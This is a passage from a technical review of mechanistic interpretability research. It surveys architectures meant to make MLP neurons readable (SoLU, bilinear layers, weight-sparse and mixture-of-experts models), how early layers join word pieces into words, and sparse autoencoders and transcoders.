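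Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read and probably makes others harder. Someone who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could also wrongly believe they understood everything. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure because a single meaning among a neuron's strong activations turned out to be poor evidence that the whole neuron has one meaning. This is especially true in a design like SoLU, which pushes strong activations to have a single meaning.

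Performance fell when SoLU alone discouraged features from sharing neurons and recovered when the LayerNorm let them share again, which is also evidence for superposition. The researchers call this evidence circumstantial, but it means that the best-known attempt to attribute the difficulty to the architecture supported superposition instead.

### Layers that are pure multiplication

In an ordinary MLP layer, the activation function prevents researchers from multiplying the weights out into a table. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study gated layers that don't have one:

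$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,(W_{\text{gate}}\,x \odot W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, so everything the layer computes is a sum of products of two inputs. Suppose we want to know what makes the layer write in some direction u, such as the direction for "plays basketball". The amount it writes is

$$u \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

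The matrix Q has one entry for every pair of inputs. It is computed from the weights alone, so it is the same for every text. The second form breaks Q into eigenvectors $v_i$, which are perpendicular input directions. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the size and sign of the effect of its direction. If only a few eigenvalues are large, we can ignore the other directions.

An AND gate, such as the one for Michael Jordan, appears in the weights as a pair of eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. Let a be is_Michael and b be is_Jordan, and let the layer write a × b. Q then has 0 on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the expansion is the identity from Chan's multiplication example, a × b = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4. This gives 1 − 0 = 1 for Michael Jordan and ¼ − ¼ = 0 for Michael Duncan.

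Pearce and colleagues found such a pair in a six-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. One output feature of an MLP layer was active on words such as "not" and "never" and made "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely. The feature's two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. The strongest interactions were between input features for negation and input features that made words such as "bad" more likely, and neither kind had much effect without the other. So when the current word is "not" and the model would otherwise predict "bad", the layer makes "good" more likely instead. An estimate based on only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation.

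The researchers chose this example by hand, but they also checked many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on the texts where the feature was active. They also tried the method on an image classifier that they knew had learned to label handwritten digits by their similarity to one image of a 1, and a single large eigenvalue in its weights revealed that rule.

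Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU layers. With the same amount of training data, a small bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

The weakness is that someone has to supply the direction u. Near the output it can come from the unembedding, but in the middle of a deep model Pearce and colleagues took it from sparse autoencoders. The results then depend again on a sample of text, and also on the autoencoder. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. Eigenvectors also have to be at right angles to each other, which features in superposition are not, so each eigenvector does not necessarily have a single meaning.

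*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the idea to attention by replacing the softmax pattern with the product of two linear patterns. The whole model is then a polynomial, if we ignore the rescaling before each layer. An attention layer of this kind has degree 5 and a bilinear MLP has degree 2, so one block has degree 10 and two blocks have degree 100. The full table of coefficients for a deep model is too large to write out, although the paper shows how to store it as a chain of smaller tables. Bilinear layers therefore make the algebra of a single MLP layer tractable, but the number of terms still grows rapidly when they are stacked, as it does with attention layers.

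### Models with almost no weights

A neuron in an ordinary large model has thousands of weights, and almost any of them might matter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights were exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training.

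A neuron in such a model can read and write only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates would use up many of the model's limited nonzero weights. The individual axes of the residual stream also become meaningful, because rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero. The researchers also added a complete table of which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights didn't have to memorize these pairs.

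They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that had the same overall loss.

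One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes, each a neuron or a single coordinate, and 9 connections.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

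This completely describes what two neurons do in a task, and both are in the first MLP layer, where Anthropic's researchers had been stuck. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, and the explanation of it predicted a mistake. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers learned something about dense models that they had not built in. The explanation covers the MLP layers less well, since it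 leaves out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels, which have 1,217 connections between them.

Gao and colleagues picked circuits to explain because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers at random. They removed one weight at a time and found where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to predict where each weight matters, such as near the words "called" or "shouted".

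They tested each program by restoring the weight only where the program predicted it mattered. To pass, this had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage on new text, and restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25 percent. By this standard, they could reliably explain 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model and 9.6 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense version of the second model and 0.4 percent in the smallest Pythia model. Even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights have no explanation of this kind.

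Sparse models are much less efficient than models with bilinear layers. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making the weights sparser made circuits smaller but predictions worse, while enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights improved both. However, Barez and colleagues report that it is still difficult to keep these models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

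### Many neurons, few of them active

Another way to reduce the pressure on features to share neurons is to provide more neurons and let only a few be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model with 8,192 neurons per MLP layer on TinyStories. At every token, each MLP layer keeps its eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Unlike SoLU, this leaves no small activations that could carry other features.

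They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron was active in new passages. The neuron was inactive in half of these, and the other half included weaker activations. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were right 61 percent of the time for a dense model with the same loss and 67 percent for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so most of the gain came from limiting how many neurons are active rather than from adding neurons. The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the right word at least 95 percent of its normal probability.

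The dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the readable model, so the readable model needed far more weights to predict equally well. Korznikov and colleagues are hopeful about the trade-off at larger scales. In their 35 models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 lowered performance by about as much as a 2.3-fold increase in width could restore.

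They also ran the comparison in reverse by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each sparse neuron's role was mostly spread across about 20 ordinary neurons, and each ordinary neuron drew mostly on about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined a feature that predicts body parts after "own" with one that predicts expressions of time after "upon". Imitating a readable layer with fewer neurons was enough to make those neurons polysemantic. On this evidence, the architectural view and the superposition view are compatible, because the design sets how many neurons are available and features share neurons when there are too few.

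However, children's stories contain few facts about the world, so the model never had to recognize thousands of names like Michael Jordan, which is the hardest part of the problem.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, so few neurons are active at once. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports that this design has become the dominant choice for scaling language models. Developers adopted it to save computing power, but it might also make neurons easier to read. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that features in toy models shared neurons less when a smaller fraction of the experts was active.

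Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 real models, using the probes Gurnee and colleagues had used on Pythia. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. A single neuron in an expert often identified a concept almost perfectly, while dense models usually needed several neurons. The effect was stronger in models that use a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses 1 billion per token, did better than the dense OLMo 7B, so size alone doesn't explain the effect.

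The comparison favored the experts in two ways, though. The researchers reported the best result for each concept, and they had more results to choose from in the mixture-of-experts models, which had one per expert in every layer, than in a dense model, which had one per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. Experts work this way in practice, but it means that part of the result is due to the router's sorting and not to the neuron.

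A second study seems to contradict the first. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each coordinate of a layer's output. They then scored how much better each description fitted new passages than a description written for another coordinate.

| Model | Loss | Readability | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
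| Standard mixture of experts | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Wide experts | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The standard mixture of experts was the least readable of the three, and randomly rotating its output made it no less readable. But this comparison looked at coordinates of the layer's output, not neurons. Every expert writes a whole vector to the same residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so we would expect a rotation to make no difference. Neurons inside the experts can still be readable, as Herbst and colleagues found.

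The last row shows a new design in which each of 768 small experts reads the whole stream but writes only to its own coordinate. The router picks 38 experts per token. This design gives the output meaningful axes. Readability was about the same at every depth, including the early layers. But the scores come only from passages that activate a coordinate strongly, so they have the same weakness as the SoLU test.

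The loss column shows why a company might still not choose the readable design. It had a lower loss than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token, but the standard mixture of experts had a much lower loss than both with only 3.3 percent more computation. A readable design has to compete with the best alternative, even if it was built to improve on the dense layer.

Readable neurons may not need a special architecture. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that when data fall into distinct clusters, many neurons in a standard MLP each come to respond mainly to one cluster. The layer then behaves somewhat like a mixture of experts without a router. If text has enough of this structure, the same architecture could produce clean neurons for some features and mixed ones for others.

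### Models already in use

Even a perfectly interpretable architecture would not explain the models people use today. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that the largest models cost millions of dollars to train, so if a new architecture reduced performance, a company would have to spend millions more to get an equally good model. They thought it would be hard to persuade companies to do this, even for a dramatic gain in interpretability.

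It may be possible to convert an existing model instead. The Swish function in a SwiGLU layer is x · sigmoid(βx), usually with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero while continuing to train TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. This took 400 million tokens, compared with 3 trillion for the original training. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of extra training without the change, and the gap was still closing. The experiment shows that conversion takes little additional training, but they measured only the loss and did not test whether the converted layers are readable.

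Gao and colleagues left an existing dense model unchanged and trained a sparse one to match it. They also trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. In a test with four-layer models, they found the coordinate in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change for the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of behavior, such as deception, because matching one of the most capable models on all text would be far too expensive.

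## Do early layers build words by a mechanism that can be described?

GPT-2 has no token for "Libertarian", so it receives "Liber" and "tarian", two pieces with little meaning of their own, and has to treat them as one word. If early MLP layers are lookup tables, this word is one entry among many thousands, and there is little to describe beyond the list. If they apply a general procedure to any pieces they receive, researchers could describe that procedure once for all words.

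Models do join the pieces of split words. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector at the last piece of a split word in Llama 2 7B and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64 percent of the time. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found further evidence of this process. At most positions, a simple classifier can identify the current and previous tokens from the residual stream. At the last token of a split word, or of a name like "Star Wars", this information fades within the first few layers.

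### How attention finds the other piece

At "tarian", the MLP layer has no information about "Liber" until an attention head brings some. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed from the weights alone that the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 is set up to do this. GPT-2 represents each token as a token vector e plus a position vector p, so a head's score from position i to an earlier position j is

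$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)^\top W\,(e_j+p_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top(e_j+p_j)}{\sigma_j}$$

where W and b come from the head's weights and σ is the factor by which the model rescales each vector. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them compares the two tokens and ignores their positions. Kamoda and colleagues computed it for "tarian" against all 50,257 tokens, and in head 4 "Liber" came first. In head 7, "iens" gave its highest scores to " sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens", and "Jackson" favored "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

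They then tested how well each head's scores pick out token pairs that are common in web text. They used AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a genuine partner outscores a random token, so guessing gives 0.5. Head 7 reached 0.88 and head 4 reached 0.69. Head 1 reached only 0.40 because it mostly attends to copies of the current token.

Two other terms depend only on position. One rises steadily toward the current token and the other oscillates, but their sum puts most of the attention on the last few tokens. "Liber" gets a high score because it is both close to "tarian" and related to it.

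This explains where the heads attend, but not what they copy or what the MLP layer does with it. The account of attention is also incomplete, because Kamoda and colleagues have not found the "switch" that turns the process off for words that are already whole and don't need joining to a neighbor.

### What the MLP layer adds

Busigin and Pinter studied the next step by intervening on Llama 2 7B. To have a reference for a correctly joined word, they took words that have their own token and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They called a split successful if, near the end of the network, the vector at the last piece closely matched the vector the model computes for the intact word. This similarity, which they call canonicity, also predicts the model's output. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token was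 the same as for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth.

Failures can look strange to a human reader. The model handles the split "ad|vanced", but after "advance|d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

One way to separate the effects of attention from those of the MLP layer is to compare a successful split with a failed one that shares a piece with it. "Po|or" works but "err|or" fails, and since both end in "or", the difference has to come from information that attention brings from the first piece. "Folder" works but "food" fails when both are split after "fo". Attention brings almost the same information in both cases, so the difference lies in how the model processes the last piece.

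They then used activation patching, copying one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how far this moved the final vector toward the successful word. A score of 100 percent would mean the patch did as well as running the successful split.

| Shared piece | Example | Patching attention | Patching the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | poor, error | 53% | at most 28% |
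| First | folder, food | 1% | 53% |

Both 53 percent figures come from Layer 1, which is the second of the model's 32 blocks because the paper numbers layers from zero. Patches from an unrelated word recovered only 8 percent with attention and 12 percent with the MLP layer. The original attention patch also had about eight times as much effect on split words as on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so it affects more than the general flow of information between neighboring tokens. But each original patch recovers only about half of the difference, so other components contribute too.

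Most of the attention effect comes from three heads. Head 27 alone closes 17 percent of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together close 7 percent, and all three together close 39 percent. Their output only weakly resembles the intact word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two random vectors of the same dimension typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the resemblance is greater than chance would typically produce. The MLP layer combines this output with the embedding of the word's last piece.

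Busigin and Pinter argue that this combination is continuous and therefore not a lookup. They multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Average canonicity rose from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength, then fell, with no sudden step. However, a lookup table could give the same curve. If a neuron activated on "po|or" and added a stored vector for "poor", scaling that vector would also change the result gradually. The test scales the layer's output, but a rule and a table differ in how the layer responds to its input.

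### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to build, though fewer layers per piece. In Llama 2 7B, the vector at the last piece is about 80 percent of the way to the right word by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces help pass the information along. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the vectors at all the middle positions, canonicity fell by up to 9 percent for three-piece words and 21 percent for five-piece words. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and the next position took over about one layer later.

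All twelve models tested, from eight families, joined the pieces of words in the same two steps. For two-piece words, the joining happens mostly in the first 6 to 30 percent of layers. For five of the models, the table gives the layer by which 80 percent of the gap has closed, counting the first layer as 0.

| Model | How it encodes position | Layers | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
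| GPT-J 6B | Rotation | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotation | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | Penalty for distance | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned vectors | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned vectors | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Size, training data, tokenizer and activation function don't explain why models with rotation need fewer layers than those with learned position vectors. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotation lets a head find the previous token in one step, while a model with learned vectors first has to compute how far apart two tokens are. They have not tested this, and the GPT-2 weights make it less obvious, because the first attention layer already favors close tokens, though it may do so less sharply than in models with rotation.

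In GPT-2 XL, patching the entire vector at the last piece after Layer 1 closes only 2 percent of the gap, compared with about 60 percent in Llama 2. If the smallest GPT-2 is similar to XL, the first-layer heads that match "tarian" with "Liber" only start a process that takes several more layers.

Busigin and Pinter could also predict from early-layer vectors whether a split would succeed. They averaged the vectors of successful splits and of failed ones, took the difference as a direction, and scored new words by how far their vectors lay along it. In Llama 2, this separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction found from isolated words still scored 0.91 on different words in sentences. These scores are somewhat inflated because the test left out the middle 60 percent of splits, where success is least clear.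 The direction indicates only whether the pieces have combined, not which word they form or how.

This study could not have included "libertarian" because GPT-2 has no single token for it, so there is no intact version to compare with. The same is true of most names and technical terms, where joining matters most.

The evidence for those words comes mainly from Kaplan and colleagues, who turned the vectors that Llama 2 forms for split words into new vocabulary entries. They fitted a mapping back to the embedding space and trained a small adjustment, but left the rest of the model unchanged. The model then predicted Wikipedia text almost as well with the new entries as without them (51.9 percent of tokens correct, compared with 52.2 percent). The vector at the last piece of a naturally split word can therefore work much like an ordinary embedding. But in the repetition test, 23 percent of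 split words could not be recovered from any layer, so either the model doesn't fully join their pieces or the test can't detect that it does.

### Early layers also use distant text

If early layers only joined tokens into words, they would need just the last few tokens. Google DeepMind tested this in a side study to its work on athletes. The team ran arbitrary passages through a model, then ran only the last five or ten tokens of each, and compared the residual stream at the final token. Before comparing, they subtracted the average vector, because all tokens partly share it and it would make any two look alike.

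The two versions were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, though not identical even there, and the similarity fell gradually over about the first ten layers. Even after the first layer, keeping five tokens preserved far more than keeping only the current one, so early layers do draw on nearby text. The similarity in early layers therefore isn't simply a result of the vectors still consisting mostly of the current token.

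The results also depended on the token. After the first layer, word pieces and less common words looked almost exactly the same with ten tokens of context as they did in the full passage. Punctuation changed a lot, and common words such as "the" changed noticeably. The team guesses that the model has to join a piece like "tarian" to its neighbor before it can do anything else with it, while "the" is already complete, so the model can start adding information from further back right away.

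Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, shows what some of that distant information is for. Six of the twelve heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small spread their attention widely over the text, and they don't include heads 4 and 7, which matched pieces in the examples above. The amount a neuron receives from such a head is an average over earlier tokens, weighted by attention. The difficulty is that each weight depends on every other token, because the softmax divides by a total over the whole text. For these broad heads, that total varies little from one ordinary text to another, so Gibson measured it once on a single "calibration text" and treated it as fixed. The six heads' combined contribution to a neuron then becomes approximately

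$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i \cdot c(x_i)$$

where $\text{pos}_i$ depends on how far back token i is and $c(x_i)$ is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. Sorting the vocabulary by that number shows what kind of text excites the neuron. For neuron 704, the top of the list has "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and the bottom has "color", "Texas" and "GOP". It distinguishes British and other Commonwealth English from American English. The calibration text had not activated it, so Gibson found it without ever seeing it respond.

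The method found over a hundred such neurons, for topics including astronomy, religion and code. On 1,000 web texts, the estimated contribution of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95 with their actual contribution. The estimate is less accurate for texts with an unusual number of words like "the" and "of", such as the Bible. Gibson also measured everything with "the" as the current token, and Google DeepMind found more long-range processing for that kind of token. When the current token is a piece of a word, the same neurons might receive much the same signal but respond to it less.

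These neurons show that at least part of a first MLP layer can be read from its weights. But they are an easy case, because a neuron that distinguishes British from American English adds up many small clues, and that sum can be read directly from a table with one number per token. Recognizing "Libertarian" requires an AND gate, like the one for "Michael Jordan", which no such table can represent.

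### Rule or table

The simplest table would list token sequences and the word each stands for. This can't be the whole mechanism, because models can recognize words from sequences they have never seen. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split the text of 20 benchmarks at random places where the tokenizer would never split it. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93 percent of its normal performance, and 91 percent when every character was a separate token. Llama 3.1 8B kept 88 and 79 percent, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73 and 62 percent. A word has so many possible splits that a model could hardly store them all, even if training had included them.

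Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found that models given text as single characters rebuild many of the original tokens internally. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers reduced the number of tokens the models recovered. Removing the recovered words from the residual stream early on made the models much worse at answering questions.

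Some direct evidence also supports a shared rule. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) took 3,432 words that have their own token and can also be split into two tokens. They processed the two pieces separately, added the resulting vectors and applied the same rotation for every word. They fitted the rotation on 80 percent of the words and tested whether it led to the right whole word for the rest. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse it often did, at most depths. In Llama 3 it worked only moderately well at the embedding and failed almost immediately after that, unless the model had processed both pieces together. In every model it worked better for words that divide into meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words like "progress". These results show that adding the pieces would often give roughly the right answer, but they don't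 show that the layers actually add them.

Feucht and colleagues argue for the other side. Llama 2 splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and the meanings of those pieces don't reveal the meaning of the word, so the connection has to be stored somewhere. Models also represent real words differently from invented ones. When Kaplan and colleagues shuffled the pieces of real words to make nonsense words, a simple classifier distinguished the two with 89 percent accuracy from the vector at the last piece. At the second-to-last piece, before the word was complete, its accuracy was only 61 percent. We wouldn't expect this difference from a rule that treated all combinations alike.

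Kaplan and colleagues think the MLP layers retrieve words from an "inner lexicon". They artificially split words such as "eating" into pieces and, at the last piece, removed only the MLP outputs that already resembled the whole word, which came from about 5 percent of the layers. The share of words that the model reassembled fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the MLP layers produce the word's representation, but they could do so by applying a rule instead of looking the word up in a table.

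Engineers have since built the table explicitly. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module that DeepSeek added to a language model. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up a stored vector and adds it to the stream. A gate reduces the vector's effect when it doesn't fit the context. With the same number of weights and the same computation per token, the model reached a loss of 1.622 with the table and 1.634 without it. At the last token of names, layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled layer 12 of the ordinary model. That fits an example the paper takes from earlier work, in which a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents only the country Wales in its first layers, a royal title by layer 4, and Diana herself at layer 6. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has Engram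 layers.

Engram shows that a literal table can take over much of what early layers do, but not that ordinary MLP layers do it the same way. A pure table also may not be the best design. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) tested versions that compute entries partly from the vectors of the tokens involved. In a small model, these versions predicted text better than Engram at every table width tried.

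Some of this disagreement may come from which words researchers study. The best evidence for a rule comes mainly from words that have their own token, as most common words do, while the best arguments for a lookup table concern words and names that don't. When a researcher splits "poor" into pieces, the word's meaning is already stored in the embedding table. The early layers only have to work out which word the pieces spell, and a fairly general rule could do much of that. "Libertarian" and "Michael Jordan" have no entry in the embedding table, so any information the model has about them must be in the weights of its layers, and a spelling rule can't supply it.

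### The missing experiment

Researchers know roughly where and in which layers the pieces of a word come together, and what attention and the MLP layer each contribute, but not how the MLP weights encode any particular word. None of these studies traces the joining of a word to individual neurons, and attempts to list a model's inner vocabulary have had little success. Feucht and colleagues scanned 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences in which information about the component tokens fades in the early layers. They found about 1,800 in Llama 2, but fewer than half were split words or names, and they missed nearly all the split words in the text.

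Deleting weights would not settle whether the layer uses a rule or a table, because damage to either could affect many words at once. In a compact table, like the fact-storing layers built at Stanford, each weight can depend on the whole list, so the damage would not be limited to single words.

A better experiment would test whether a short description of the layer also works for new words. Researchers could record an early MLP layer's inputs and outputs for several thousand split words, then fit a function with far fewer weights than the layer. They would replace the layer with this function and test the model on other words, whose pieces had all appeared in the first set but never together. If the model still joined the pieces nearly as well as before, the function would be a general rule that people could study. If the function worked only for the words used to fit it, and needed more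 weights for every batch of words added, that would suggest that the layer uses a lookup table, although the researchers might also have chosen the wrong kind of function.

The test would have to include naturally split words and names, which have no whole-word token, so it would use the repetition prompt instead. It should also score spelling and meaning separately, by prompting the model both to repeat "Libertarian" and to describe what a libertarian believes. A function could pass the spelling test on new words and fail the meaning test, in which case early layers would use a rule to recognize words and a table to look up their meanings.

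## Do sparse substitutes show what an MLP layer computes?

If features share neurons, a layer may have a simple description that describing each neuron would not reveal. Researchers have tried to find it by training a second network to imitate part of the model. This network has many more units than the original, but only a few are active at a time. Many of these units respond to one recognizable thing, as a good feature should. Researchers disagree about whether the model itself computes with these features or whether they are only an efficient way to reproduce its activations.

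### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose about the simplest language model that nobody understood, with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion examples of the layer's activations. If a is the list of 512 activations at one token, an SAE computes

$$f_i=\text{ReLU}\big(e_i\cdot(a-b)+c_i\big),\qquad \hat a=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

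Each feature has a vector $e_i$, which determines how active it is, and a direction $d_i$ of length 1, which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat a$. Training adjusts these vectors and the constants b and $c_i$ to minimize

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty proportional to the total feature activation. The team mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. That many directions can add up to the same list of 512 numbers in countless ways, and the penalty favors sums with few features.

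The sparsity penalty also causes some error. If a single feature of strength s is present and the SAE gives it an activation of f, the total loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE gives a feature of strength 1 an activation of 0.9 and misses any feature weaker than 0.1.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The feature's direction gave a weight of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

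To see whether this was typical, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using samples from the whole range of activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. In another test, a language model used a description of each unit to predict which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where chance would give 50 percent. This is good evidence that the model uses the features, because SAE training doesn't use the layer's output weights.

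Before settling on SAEs, the team tried to train models whose neurons would not share features. The neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in situation A, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A mixed neuron can therefore lower the usual training loss even without superposition.

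### How many features a dictionary has

The features the SAE found depended on how many the researchers asked for. With 512 features, it had one for base64, the encoding that Elhage and colleagues had found a neuron for. With 4,096 it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. Of the three, one seemed to respond to letters in base64 and another to digits. This distinction is useful because the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The researchers didn't understand the third feature until they decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text.

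Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that an ideal set of features exists and that smaller dictionaries summarize it. If so, splitting does little harm, but the size of a dictionary still does not show how many features the model has. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 features for 512 neurons.

Larger dictionaries reproduce the layer better. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. With the largest dictionary and a low penalty on activation, it kept 94.5 percent. The researchers warn that each additional percentage point may require more features than the last.

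### From contents to computation

An SAE on a layer's activations describes what the layer has computed, but not how. Even if we have features for both the residual stream before an MLP layer and the layer's output, it is hard to work out how the first set produces the second, because an output feature may depend on dozens of neurons, each with its own activation function. In the AND gate for Michael Jordan, is_Michael has an effect only if is_Jordan is present, and dozens of neurons mean dozens of such conditions.

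Researchers can measure the connection between an input feature and an output feature on one text, but the result may not hold on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an input feature for Polish surnames that activates some output feature. From one text, we can't tell whether English surnames would also activate that output feature, or whether Polish surnames always activate it.

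Their solution is to imitate the whole layer instead of its activations. A transcoder has the same form as a standard MLP layer but is much wider:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

It takes the layer's input x, and training minimizes $\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$. Each feature reads from the residual stream with one vector and writes to it with another, as a neuron does. The effect of feature i on the input of feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is then

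$$z_i(x)\times(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

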